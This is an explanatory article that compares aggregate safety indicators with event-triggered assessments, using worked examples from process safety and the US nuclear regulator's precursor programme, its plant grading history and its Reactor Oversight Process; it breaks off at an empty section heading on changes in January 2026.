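# Aggregate and event-triggered measures of safety performance in high-hazard industries and AI development

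## What is the difference between measuring safety by totals and by single events?

Regulators of high-hazard industries such as nuclear power, oil refining and aviation judge an operator's safety in two main ways. They track aggregate indicators, which are totals, rates or indexes over a period, such as the number of emergency shutdowns at a power station in a year. They also carry out event-triggered assessments, which examine the severity and causes of a single event that meets a set criterion. Early forms of both now exist for companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

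Totals and single events both stand in for a more direct measure, the number of catastrophic accidents an operator has. For a single plant, that number is nearly always zero, whether the plant is run well or badly. A plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year has about a 98% chance of going 20 years without one, and a plant a hundred times safer is almost certain to do so. A 20-year record without a catastrophe therefore barely helps an inspector tell the two apart.

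In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) says that accidents can be used to measure safety only if enough of them happen in the period to give a meaningful rate. He says this depends on whether one looks at a whole industry or a single site. By his figure, well over 10,000 miners a year were dying in Chinese coal mines, so the death rate was the real test of safety in that industry, however many audits were done. At a single site, many years may pass without a death, so there is no meaningful annual rate, and one death does not show that safety is getting worse. The site's managers and regulators have to count something more frequent or learn more from each event.

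### The parts of each measure

An aggregate indicator has four parts: a counted event, an exposure, a time window and a threshold.

Counting events requires a careful definition of what counts. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel led by James Baker recommended that the company count its fires, among other things, and had to define a fire. The definition included soot inside a distillation tower and a shorted 120-volt switch, but not a fire in an office rubbish can. Hopkins advises counting failures as close to the accident as possible, and moving back to earlier, milder ones only as far as needed to have enough to count.

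Exposure is the amount of activity in which events could occur, measured in units such as reactor hours, flights or miles. A rate is the number of events divided by exposure. At the Texas City refinery, losses of containment (spills and other escapes of material) rose from 399 to 607 between 2002 and 2004, but without a measure of exposure, we can't tell how much of the increase came from greater activity at the refinery.

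A total taken over a short time window includes few events, so it varies more by chance, while a longer window makes the total steadier but slower to respond. Even with a well-chosen window, there is usually a lag between a decline in safety and a change in the indicator, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Joint CSNI/CNRA Report on Regulatory Uses of Safety Performance Indicators* (2006).

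The threshold is the value at which the regulator's response changes. Five of the 14 national regulators in the agency's survey said that one purpose of their indicators is to trigger extra inspections or investigations. Such an inspection is still not an event-triggered assessment, because a total triggered it and there may be no single event to explain.

A plain count also gives a small leak the same weight as a large cloud of flammable vapour. One remedy is a severity weight, a number that makes a serious event count for more than a minor one in the total. For this reason, *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, has companies track the number of events, their rate, and a rate adjusted for severity.

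An event-triggered assessment has a trigger, an investigation, a severity judgment and a response. In the United States, nuclear operators must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Reviewers check each report against a list of criteria, which includes a scram (the rapid shutdown of a reactor) with complications such as a loss of power to safety equipment, and any event that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to reactor core damage. Reviewers dropped 141 of the 165 reports issued in 2024 and sent the other 24 for further review (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

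The investigation establishes what failed and why. The response may be no action, a repair, or a reactive inspection, which is triggered by an event rather than a schedule. These parts do not always come in order. For some events, the NRC makes a rough severity estimate within several days to help decide how large the reactive inspection should be, then makes a fuller estimate after the inspectors report.

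Experts can judge severity, but nuclear regulators usually calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how an accident could unfold. The analyst starts from a disturbance, such as a loss of outside electricity, and draws a tree of the things that must then work, including the shutdown, the emergency generators and the cooling pumps. At each branch the equipment works or fails, with a probability based largely on the record of similar parts. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that sequence, then adds the chances of all the sequences that end in a damaged core to get the total probability of core damage.

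To score a real event, the analyst marks whatever failed in the event as failed in the model, leaves everything else at its ordinary probability, and runs the model again. The result is the conditional core damage probability, which is the modelled chance that the core would have been damaged given that this event occurred. *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, a conference paper from the NRC, explains the reasoning in terms of unfinished accidents, in which further failures would have led to a loss of core cooling. The probability does not explain why the event happened, so a guide from ETSON, the network of European technical safety organisations, pairs the calculation with an ordinary investigation of causes.

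### Three distinctions that cut across this one

The difference between totals and single events is separate from the difference between leading and lagging indicators, though people often confuse the two. In the simple definitions from CCPS's *How does your organization measure process safety performance?* (2008), lagging indicators measure outcomes, such as the number of incidents, and leading indicators measure safety management activities that people believe are useful for predicting future performance. A total can be lagging, like the yearly number of leaks, or leading, like the share of safety tests that staff complete on time.

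Single events are harder to classify as leading or lagging indicators. In October 2024 an emergency diesel generator at the Waterford nuclear plant in Louisiana failed during a 24-hour test, and the NRC assessed that single failure although no emergency had required the generator. A guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive formally defines leading indicators to include failures found by routine checks, but elsewhere it treats a failure in testing as lagging because it shows that a protection was already defective. Hopkins, who found the inconsistency, thinks the label matters little as long as the indicator measures whether the protections work. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's task group on indicators also found considerable uncertainty about what "leading" meant and left the question to another forum.

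A precursor is an event or condition that completes part of the path to an accident without causing one. Regulators count both accidents and precursors, and they also investigate individual cases of each. Hunter counts ten precursors at US reactors in 2024, which is an aggregate indicator. The NRC's special inquiry into Three Mile Island assessed a single accident, which damaged a reactor core in 1979.

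Some precursors are useful only as individual warnings. Before the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia, there was an incident of unusually low temperatures, which Hopkins says the company should have treated as a warning. It could not have been made into an indicator, because nobody would have thought to define and count such incidents in advance.

The most harmful mistake has been to confuse worker injuries with major accidents. Falls, crushed hands and vehicle collisions account for most injuries, and they may have little to do with whether a plant is about to release toxic gas or explode. Hopkins remarks that no one would judge how safely an airline flies by the number of days its staff lose to injury. At Texas City, the injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average.

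Totals and single-event assessments can each cover either personal injuries or process hazards such as explosions. An injury rate and a leak rate are both totals, but only the leak rate bears on explosions. An inquiry into one worker's fall from a ladder is an event-triggered assessment, but it may reveal nothing about the pipework. The Baker panel confused the type of indicator with the hazard it measured. It blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators, although the problem with the injury rate was that it measured the wrong hazard. The panel then recommended a new lagging indicator made up of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries. Hopkins thinks the recommendation was right but the diagnosis was muddled, and the panel's text supports his view.

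### Two invented plants

Suppose two nuclear plants run for the same number of hours in a year. At each, four protective layers stand between a disturbance and damage to the core, and each layer fails independently one time in 100. Plant A has four scrams, and every layer works every time. Plant B has one scram, in which three of the four layers fail and only the fourth works.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
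|---|---|---|
| Scrams in the year | 4 | 1 |
| Layers that failed in each scram | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Chance of core damage, given each scram | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |
| Sum of these chances over the year | 4 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

Suppose Plant A has four scrams in a year, all without losing safety equipment, and Plant B has one that creates at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage. By count, Plant A is four times worse, and a regulator with a threshold of three scrams a year would act only on Plant A. Assessing each event reverses the ranking. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the threshold for a precursor high enough to exclude scrams in which no safety equipment was lost, so none of Plant A's would qualify. Plant B's would count as a "significant" precursor.

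An event like Plant B's happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in June 1985. The main supply of water to the steam generators failed, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve then stuck open before the crew recovered. The NRC also scored that event at one in 100. The invented plants are unrealistic mainly because their layers are independent. In real plants, layers can share a power supply or a maintenance crew, so one cause can disable several at once, and the model has to allow for this.

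The two orderings differ because the regulator is asking two questions. A count helps answer one of them, whether performance is changing. If Plant A used to have one scram a year and now has four, some part of its upkeep may have got worse. The scrams matter even though each was harmless, because each required the protective layers to act. Travers (1998) suggested in *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* that a fall in such demands across the US industry had helped reduce the number of precursors in 1997 to five.

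An event assessment helps explain how close an event came to causing an accident and why, but it doesn't show a trend. Plant B may have had unrelated bad luck three times, or it may have neglected three systems for years, and only the investigation can determine which.

The two measures can also give different results for a whole country. Britain's nuclear regulator reviewed 14 years of reported events and found that the total had risen in recent years but the number with nuclear safety significance had not, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulator charts progress of event reporting*.

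Either measure can produce false alarms and missed warnings. A false alarm signals danger where there is none. For example, if lightning caused all four of Plant A's scrams, a regulator who sends inspectors to look for bad maintenance is wasting their time. A missed warning occurs when the measure fails to signal a real danger, as when the count gives no reason to visit Plant B. Lowering a threshold reduces missed warnings but increases false alarms.

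Event assessments also miss a slow decline made up of many small failures, each too minor to meet the trigger. The risk model may leave out the relevant accident path as well. Travers reported that about 15 percent of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved initiating events or conditions that the plants' own risk studies had not specifically included. This is a good reason to keep the investigation separate from the calculation, since an investigator can notice a failure that the model leaves out. As for totals, all the regulators in the survey by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recognised that indicators alone do not give a complete picture, and they use them alongside inspections and the investigation of events.

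### Adding up event scores

A regulator can also combine the two measures by summing event scores. The last row of the table does this for the invented plants, weighting each event by its conditional core damage probability. The NRC has an actual index of this kind. In the form that Travers gives, the index for a year is the sum of the conditional core damage probabilities of all that year's precursors, divided by the exposure, measured in years of reactor operation.

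Unlike a count of the same events, this index can depend mostly on a few of them. Hunter lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them make up about 65 percent of the total risk but less than 3 percent of the count. The NRC publishes both the index and the count, and neither shows a statistically significant trend over that decade.

A drawback of this weighting is that one event can swing the result. The index fell nearly fortyfold, from 24 in a million per reactor-year in 1996 to 0.62 in a million in 1997. Much of the difference probably comes from a single loss of outside power at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in February 1996, which the NRC scored at two in 1,000. The drop is therefore not good evidence of a fortyfold improvement in how Americans were running their reactors. Travers also warned that summed scores can count some risk twice, and said the staff used them mainly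 to follow relative trends.

Precursor totals are also of limited use for judging a single site. The NRC's precursor programme aimed to assess the combined risk from all operating plants over a period, not the risk from individual plants, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Even precursors are scarce at any one site. The South Texas Project had only one on record, from 1993, until analysts identified three more in 2024. Three in a year is ample reason to examine each of them, but four in the site's whole history are too few to show a trend.

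## How did nuclear regulators come to use both measures?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed its event assessments and its aggregate measures separately over about 25 years, mostly in response to particular failures. Event assessment began as a way to check a risk model against what happened at real plants.

### From a risk model to a precursor programme

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power, estimated the likelihood of accidents too rare to count. In 1978 a review group, the Lewis committee, concluded that accident paths the study had not identified might add a small amount to the total risk. The committee recommended that the NRC make more use of operating data and apply the study's methods to precursors as they occurred.

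*Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) dates the resulting programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC could start quickly because the law already required plants to report failures of safety functions. The programme's first major report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. It reviewed 529 in detail, kept 169 as precursors and classed 52 of those as significant. About 38% of the significant ones involved human error. The number of significant precursors did not appear to vary with a plant's age, type or manufacturer, so the NRC could not use those features to pick out weak plants.

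The two engineers also used the precursors to estimate how often a reactor would suffer severe core damage. The NRC summarized their estimate as between 1.7 and 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years. Three events were major contributors: a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California, and the accident at Three Mile Island, which accounted for about half of the estimate.

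A later NRC account describes the report as controversial because this estimate was comparatively high. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre that did the work, asked in his preface whether anyone could say that, in the conditions of early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island would happen every 4 years or every 100. He thought the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten to a hundred. That range was too wide to establish how safe the industry was, but the report gave the NRC a ranked list of events worth studying.

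The next report covered 1980 and 1981, when plants were making changes that the NRC had ordered after Three Mile Island. The estimated frequency of severe core damage fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. Sattison describes the number of precursors per year as about the same, although by his own figures it rose from an average of 15 to 29. He attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protective features and failures that were less often linked to one another.

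The programme was poorly suited to supervising individual plants because it was designed to estimate the risk from the whole industry and because it was slow. In 1984 the analysts skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up, and did not finish those two years until 1997. They also changed their selection criteria and models so often that Sattison thinks it inappropriate to draw overall risk trends from the reports.

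### Grades, indicators and the watch list

The NRC relied on its staff's opinion to judge individual plants. In the 1970s it gave reactors letter grades twice a year. According to *Reactor Oversight Process* (Lochbaum, 2016), a critical history written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, the scale ran from A for exceptional to C for acceptable, with no failing grade, and Three Mile Island had Bs before its accident.

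The accident led to two new institutions. One was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the chief executives of the utilities founded to push plants towards excellence rather than just compliance. The IBEW Journal (2001), an electrical workers' union magazine, reported that INPO created a set of performance indicators in the early 1980s to measure the plants' achievements each year.

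The NRC's own response was the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). According to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), it grew out of a recommendation that every operator face a periodic, intensive and open review. Every 12 to 24 months, regional and headquarters staff graded each plant in seven areas, which the NRC later cut to four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. The grades were 1, 2 and 3, and even a 3 meant "acceptable". SALP was meant to make the staff pause and look at a plant as a whole, which they would not do by counting scrams or analysing one failure.

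Events at plants still surprised the NRC under SALP. After the loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse in June 1985, the NRC reconsidered how it assessed operators and added the Senior Management Meeting, where senior managers reviewed data on each site and decided whether to put it on a "watch list" of poor performers. The head of an NRC region could veto the decision, and the NRC acknowledges that after a veto the outcome sometimes did not match the plant's data.

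A place on the list usually meant a meeting with the agency's commissioners and a shutdown of one or two years to fix problems. By the NRC's estimate, such a shutdown could cost $250 million to $500 million at the prices of the time. Being listed could also hurt the company with investors. Because SALP reviews were so far apart, the NRC added another review every six months.

Alongside these judgments, the NRC introduced its own quantitative indicators in the 1980s. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), an account by the industry's lobby group, lists eight:

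- automatic scrams while the reactor was running
- activations of safety systems
- significant events
- failures of safety systems
- the forced outage rate
- forced outages due to equipment, per 1,000 hours of operation
- the workforce's collective radiation exposure
- codes for the causes of events

Most of these indicators are plain counts or rates, although someone has to judge whether an event is significant. NRC managers used the indicators along with inspection results and SALP grades when deciding whether to change their oversight of a plant.

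The industry's results on such measures improved greatly. In INPO's figures, the median plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic scrams in 1980 and none in 2000. The decline is good evidence that safety equipment was needed less often, but it made the count less useful for telling plants apart, since at least half now had a count of zero.

### Why the NRC gave up its grades

By the mid-1990s the public, the industry and Congress were complaining about the NRC's assessments. According to the NRC, critics said that its processes were subjective and its actions unpredictable, that it added up low-level violations, and that its regional offices weighed similar problems differently. Critics also objected that the agency judged issues by their "regulatory significance" rather than their risk, and so lost sight of the most important ones.

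A plant's owner could object that the watch list imposed a ruinous penalty without clear rules, while Lochbaum objects that the NRC acted too late. While SALP was in force, more than three dozen reactors had to stay shut for over a year to correct accumulated safety problems, and Dresden in Illinois spent nearly eight of SALP's last ten years on the watch list. He traces SALP's end to March 1996, when *TIME* magazine put safety problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut on its cover. Published thresholds with fixed consequences offered something to both sides, since owners would know the rules and the NRC would find it harder to delay.

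That June, the commissioners asked their staff to examine the Senior Management Meeting and see whether indicators could be used to decide which plants went on the watch list. The consultants Arthur Andersen then did a study, which was followed by a wider review of all the overlapping assessments. In March 1998 the staff proposed to score every inspection finding for its safety significance, total the scores in each area of performance and compare the totals with thresholds. This would have been a severity-weighted aggregate indicator. The commissioners were uneasy about the numerical scoring, about using enforcement to drive the assessment, and about labelling plants with colours.

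Meanwhile, the Nuclear Energy Institute had drafted a rival plan. It started from what keeps radioactive material inside a plant: intact barriers, few events that challenge them, and safety systems that work when needed. Objective indicators would measure each one, and thresholds would divide the results into three bands. The utility would deal with problems itself in the first band, the regulator would intervene in the second, and performance in the third would be unacceptable.

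The NRC brought the sides together at a four-day public workshop in autumn 1998, and its staff presented a combined design in January 1999. The staff tested the design at eight sites from May to November 1999, and a panel that included the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Union of Concerned Scientists evaluated the results. The Reactor Oversight Process replaced SALP at every operating commercial plant on 2 April 2000.

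### The design of the Reactor Oversight Process

The staff started from the agency's mission and identified what a plant must do well to support it. They called these areas cornerstones of safety. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2014), an earlier edition of the history, lists seven. Three concern the reactor: limiting the events that start accidents, keeping safety systems available, and keeping the barriers around the fuel intact. The others are emergency preparedness, radiation protection for the public, radiation protection for workers, and physical security.

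Within each cornerstone, the NRC used both indicators and inspections. The indicators objectively measured some parts of performance. Inspectors verified the indicators and examined what the indicators did not cover, and every plant received a minimum programme of inspection however good its numbers were. Inspectors recorded deficiencies as findings, and each finding received its own rating for safety significance. The NRC kept period totals separate from the close assessment of individual problems instead of merging them into one score.

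The NRC also meant its response to be predictable. A table called the Action Matrix sets out what the NRC will do as indicators and findings cross successive thresholds, up to a column in which the plant must stay shut. The NRC also defined a level of performance good enough that a plant would get only the minimum attention. The stated aims included maintaining safety and reducing unnecessary regulatory burden. The new scheme rated performance as green, white, yellow or red, despite the commissioners' earlier unease about colours.

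When the commissioners approved the design in June 1999, they told the staff to stop exploring a system for analysing the combined risk of many minor problems. They asked instead that the process be robust enough to catch the breakdown of a whole programme, such as a plant's system for correcting its own faults. This avoided one of the old complaints about piling up trivial violations, but it left the NRC without a way to calculate the risk of a slow decline made up of many small failures.

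Lochbaum counts two reactors that stayed shut for more than a year during the first 16 years of the new process, compared with nearly two new cases a year under SALP. He notes that the NRC may have become less aggressive, or that clearer expectations and quarterly ratings may have led owners to fix problems sooner. He considers the new process far superior, but the shutdown record cannot show whether he is right, because plants were already improving before 2000 and would probably have needed fewer long repairs under any system.

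### Comparing plants across countries

Other countries did not all adopt the American design. When the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency surveyed regulators in 2003 and 2004, nine of 13 used trends in their indicators, six used thresholds, and some used both. A few had begun to turn event assessments into indicators. Belgium and Finland counted precursors, and Hungary calculated a core melt index for events.

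The most widely shared indicators came from the operators. In 1989 the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) adopted INPO's indicators for plants around the world. WANO wanted operators to exchange information and copy the best performers, so it needed a small set of indicators with strict common definitions. However, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency noted that only a few of WANO's indicators related directly to plant safety.

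WANO also combines its indicators into an index score. In 2019 INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, told a US Senate committee that the American industry was the best-performing in the world by WANO's standards. The index he showed covered 12 areas, including unplanned scrams, fuel condition, the industrial accident rate and the capability factor, which measures how much of its possible output a plant is able to produce. A country can therefore raise its score by preventing falls and shortening maintenance shutdowns. The score is a reasonable guide to how well companies run their plants, but a weaker guide to how close any plant is to a core damage accident.

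In 2000 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a framework meant to help each plant monitor itself. It started with three attributes of a safe plant (smooth operation, low risk and a positive safety attitude) and broke each down, level by level, into things that staff could count. Some of these were WANO's indicators. The designers did not intend to combine the counts into scores for the higher levels, because they thought that a single indicator might mean nothing in isolation and that declining trends should prompt a qualitative judgment. Four plants tested the framework for 15 months, and some computed aggregate scores anyway. Each plant also adapted the indicators to its own needs, which made the framework more useful to the plants but meant that their results could not be compared directly.

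The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency originally wanted a common set of indicators for regulators, but in 2002 it changed its task group's instructions from defining such a set to identifying good practice. The group held a workshop in Granada in 2004, with 53 experts from 18 countries, and reported in 2006. It found about 17 indicators that at least six regulators used, a cut-off it admitted was arbitrary. Definitions differed between countries, often because each regulator had built its indicators from data its operators already collected. The group concluded that the 17 were not a template for international comparison, and it did not foresee a common system for regulators.

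Only two of the 14 regulators gave national or international comparison as an objective of their indicators, and only one reported comparing its plants with foreign ones. The task group warned that comparing different types of plant, organisation and culture without further information could give a biased view of their safety. It was also wary of combined scores, in which a rise in one indicator can hide a fall in another. Some regulators worried that the public would rank plants inappropriately, so they preferred to publish only highly objective figures, such as radiation doses. The group accepted comparison between closely similar plants, where regulators could share enough additional information to explain why the numbers differed.

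## How does the US nuclear regulator turn counts into a rating?

Under the Reactor Oversight Process, the owner of each US reactor reports a set of performance indicators every quarter, and the NRC rates each indicator green, white, yellow or red. The indicator for unplanned scrams is the easiest to trace from raw data to the regulator's response.

### From scrams to a colour

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

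scram rate = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 hours) ÷ (hours critical in the last four quarters)

A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, so its exposure is the number of hours it spends critical. The 7,000 hours represent one year at a plant that produces 80% of its possible output.

Suppose a reactor had four unplanned scrams in the past year and was critical for 8,100 hours. Its rate is 4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,100, or about 3.5 scrams per 7,000 hours, which is rated white.

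| Colour | Scrams per 7,000 critical hours | Scrams in a year with 8,100 critical hours |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | 0 to 3 |
| White | more than 3, up to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Yellow | more than 6, up to 25 | 7 to 28 |
| Red | more than 25 | 29 or more |

Operating hours can change a reactor's rating when its scram rate is near a threshold. A reactor that had long repairs and ran for only 6,500 hours would be rated white with three scrams, because its rate would be 3.2.

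Owners report their figures within 21 days of the end of each quarter. The deadline was originally 14 days, but the NRC extended it after the industry asked for more time to get the data right. A branch chief in the NRC's regional office then reviews the figures together with recent inspection findings.

The count includes scrams that operators start by hand as well as automatic ones. Some in the industry worried that this would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor in trouble. The NRC tested a replacement for six months, concluded that it would probably miss some scrams that the existing indicator counted, and kept the original.

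The scram indicator counts every scram equally, so the invented Plant B would score about 0.9, well inside green, if it ran for 8,100 hours, even though its one scram left only a single protective layer working. A companion indicator counts only scrams with complications. The NRC tested its definition of these on past scrams that had been precursors or had led to reactive inspections, and the definition covered every one for which there was enough information. But this indicator turns white only when a plant has more than one such scram in four quarters, so Plant B would be green on both indicators. Its near-accident would affect its rating only if inspectors found a deficiency behind it.

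### Where the thresholds came from

The NRC based the threshold between green and white on the industry's own record. The Nuclear Energy Institute supplied the highest value each plant had recorded on each indicator, and the NRC picked a round number that about 95% of plants had stayed within. Another common method uses the average plus two standard deviations, but a few very bad plants would raise both figures and loosen the threshold for everyone. A white scram rate therefore means that a plant is unusual, but is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The NRC did check that a plant at the threshold would have a modelled increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in 100,000 per year.

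The higher thresholds came from probabilistic risk assessments. Analysts raised the scram rate in models of a range of plants and recorded how much the modelled frequency of core damage rose. Yellow begins where the increase reaches 1 in 100,000 per year, and red where it reaches 1 in 10,000. The NRC had no numerical definition of unacceptable risk, so it took the yellow threshold from its rules on permanent changes to a plant, under which it would not accept a larger increase. It reasoned that a decline in performance would also be permanent if nobody corrected it.

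Since an ordinary scram adds little risk in these models, the red threshold is very high. A reactor that ran for 8,100 hours in a year would need 29 scrams to reach it, or more than one every two weeks. Even in 1980, the median US plant had far fewer. The owner or the NRC would almost certainly intervene long before a plant reached 29, so the red band has little practical use for this indicator.

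Several other indicators have no red threshold, and some have no yellow one either:

- **Unplanned power changes and safety system failures.** These stop at white because the NRC could not tie them directly to risk.
- **Radioactivity and leakage in the reactor's cooling water.** These turn white at 50% of the limit in the plant's licence and yellow at 100%. They have no red threshold because a plant that exceeds the limit must shut down soon anyway.
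- **Emergency preparedness and radiation protection.** The NRC found no risk basis for saying that a particular score should close a plant.

The NRC tested the main reactor indicators on 17 reactors that its senior managers had already classed as superior, average, declining or on the watch list. The indicators generally separated the superior plants from the poor ones but were less effective for plants in between. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures matched the managers' judgments most closely, but neither indicator can turn yellow or red, however high its value. Agreement with the managers is only modest evidence that an indicator works, because critics had called their judgments subjective.

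Some thresholds rest on rough statistics. For emergency drills, the NRC estimated from past exercises that plants correctly performed 96% of key tasks, such as classifying the emergency and notifying the authorities. Its staff took the square root of that percentage, 9.7 percentage points, as the standard deviation, subtracted it from 96%, and rounded up to a threshold of 90%. They acknowledged that this might not be rigorous. The NRC expected about 120 tasks per plant in the two-year window. With that many tasks, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.7 points if all plants were equally good. A score of 91% would therefore be far lower than bad luck could explain, but the plant would still be rated green.

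### An index weighted by risk

The Mitigating Systems Performance Index applies a severity weight to the condition of a plant's safety equipment. Before the NRC adopted it in 2006, owners reported the percentage of time that each safety system was unavailable. Emergency power, for example, was rated white if it was unavailable more than 2.5% of the time. But the same percentage can mean very different risks at two plants, such as when only one has a spare generator.

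The index starts with two quantities. Unavailability is the share of time that equipment is out of service, and unreliability is the chance that it fails when it should work. An analyst compares each with an industry baseline, uses a simplified risk model to convert the difference into a change in core damage frequency, and adds the results:

index = change in core damage frequency from unavailability + change in core damage frequency from unreliability

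Suppose a plant's emergency generators were out of service 2% of the time, against a baseline of 1%. In the plant's model, the extra percentage point adds 0.4 in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. The generators also failed to start more often than the baseline, which adds another 0.8 in a million. The plant's index is the total, 1.2 in a million. The rating is green below 1 in a million, white from 1 in a million, yellow from 1 in 100,000 and red from 1 in 10,000, so this plant is white. A second plant with the same record, but with a spare generator that halved the added risk, would have an index of 0.6 in a million and be green.

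The NRC has owners calculate the index separately for five systems: high-pressure injection, heat removal, residual heat removal, emergency power and cooling water. Good results for the generators therefore can't offset poor results for the cooling pumps. Within one system, though, good availability can offset poor reliability, because the index is a sum of differences that can be positive or negative. The index covers 12 quarters instead of four, which makes sense for standby equipment that rarely fails but makes the index slower to respond.

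Unlike the industry-wide precursor index, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index covers one plant and can rise even in a year when no event required the equipment to operate. It depends on the risk model as much as the precursor index does, and it doesn't count faults in equipment outside the five systems.

### The five columns of the Action Matrix

The NRC combines the indicators with its inspection findings, which it rates separately using the same four colours. The table summarises the Action Matrix in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), which took effect in May 2026. An "input" is an indicator or finding that counts towards the plant's column.

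| Column | What puts a plant there | What the owner must do | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green inputs, apart from white findings that the owner identified itself | Correct problems through its own programme | Carries out the baseline inspections |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or more white inputs | Analyse the causes, including any that several white inputs share | Inspects the owner's analysis and discusses it with managers |
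| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow input | Also examine whether the plant's safety culture contributed | Checks independently how far the problem extends and holds a public meeting |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more yellow inputs, or one red | Obtain an outside assessment of safety culture and meet the commissioners, normally within six months | Carries out its broadest inspection, puts the owner's commitments in a letter, and considers ordering a shutdown |
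| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | Shut down and obtain an outside assessment of safety culture | Orders the shutdown and oversees any restart |

The regulator assigns a plant's column based on its most serious inputs, so a dozen green indicators cannot offset one yellow finding, though they might in a combined score such as WANO's.

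Someone at the NRC has to judge whether a plant belongs in Column 5, which has no numerical threshold. Examples of grounds for placing a plant there include repeated serious violations and a pattern of management failing to fix known problems. The NRC expects a plant to have gone through Column 4 first but does not require it.

One failure can push an indicator past its threshold and also lead to a finding. To avoid counting it twice, the NRC removes the failure from the indicator's calculation. If the indicator would still be white without it, the NRC counts both the indicator and the finding.

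### How long an input counts

An input generally counts until the owner has passed the inspection that it triggered. Suppose the reactor with four scrams had two in the third quarter of last year, one in the fourth, and one in the second quarter of this year. In July, the owner reports the rate of 3.5. Once the NRC has reviewed and posted the figures, the plant moves to Column 2, and the white input counts from 1 April, the start of the second quarter.

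By the end of September, the two oldest scrams have dropped out of the window. The plant has had no more, and with 8,350 critical hours its rate is down to 1.7, which is green. The plant still stays in Column 2 because the NRC opens a white finding, dated 1 July, that takes the indicator's place until inspectors are satisfied that the owner has understood and fixed the causes. If they finish in November, the plant returns to Column 1 on the date of their closing meeting. The owner cannot get out of Column 2 just by waiting for the old scrams to expire.

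A finding can also affect a plant's rating after it closes. Suppose inspectors later give the same plant a yellow finding, which puts it in Column 3, and close it in mid-February after a successful inspection. In March, another team presents a second suspected deficiency, which the NRC rates yellow in June. In a worked example of this kind, the NRC counts the second finding from 1 January, the first day of the quarter in which the inspectors presented it. The first finding was still open on that date, so the plant had two yellow inputs at once and goes to Column 4. It stays there until it passes the broadest inspection and meets the commitments in the NRC's letter. Backdating the second finding makes the rating harsher than the currently open findings would suggest, but it prevents an owner from benefiting when the NRC takes months to rate a problem.

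### Does the scale still separate plants?

At the end of 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors in the process were in the top of five categories and the rest were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Those in the second were Hope Creek in New Jersey, South Texas Project unit 2, VC Summer in South Carolina, and both units at Watts Bar in Tennessee. Each had one or two items of low safety significance to resolve.

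These totals understate how many plants had a problem during the year. Waterford is among the 90 because it resolved its issues before the year ended. One of the 95, Palisades in Michigan, had regained its operating status but had not yet restarted.

The 95% target that the NRC used to set its thresholds applied to each indicator separately, so it is not directly comparable with the 90 in 95. If a dozen unrelated indicators each flagged one plant in 20, only about half of all plants would be green on every one. This comparison is rough, because a badly run plant is likely to do badly on several indicators and the 95% referred to each plant's worst result over several years. Even so, a fleet that is almost entirely green on indicators and findings together has probably moved well inside the norms of the 1990s, assuming that owners report and inspectors look as carefully as before. The scram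 thresholds have not changed since the process began.

The NRC wanted the rating to identify which plants need extra attention, and a fixed standard that most plants meet can do that. The rating is much less useful for predicting which of the 90 plants is most likely to decline.

Serious findings are also rare. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045), an NRC staff paper, Gavrilas (2025) counted 84 findings above green from 2015 to 2024, or roughly one per reactor every 11 years. About 65% came to light through self-evident failures, reactive inspections, follow-up of event reports, or yearly checks by inspectors based at the plants. A plant may therefore be in Column 1 partly because nothing has yet exposed its weaknesses. Only two plants had moved to Column 3 since 2016, too few to show whether the process places the right plants in the upper columns.

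There is evidence that plants in Column 1 differ in risk. The NRC also labels findings with "cross-cutting" causes, such as human error or a failure to find and fix problems, and identifies a theme when enough findings share a cause. Gavrilas cites an NRC review in which plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have a precursor. Most findings are green and do not affect a plant's column. The pattern of their causes helped predict which plants would get worse, but the Action Matrix does not use it.

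### The changes of January 2026

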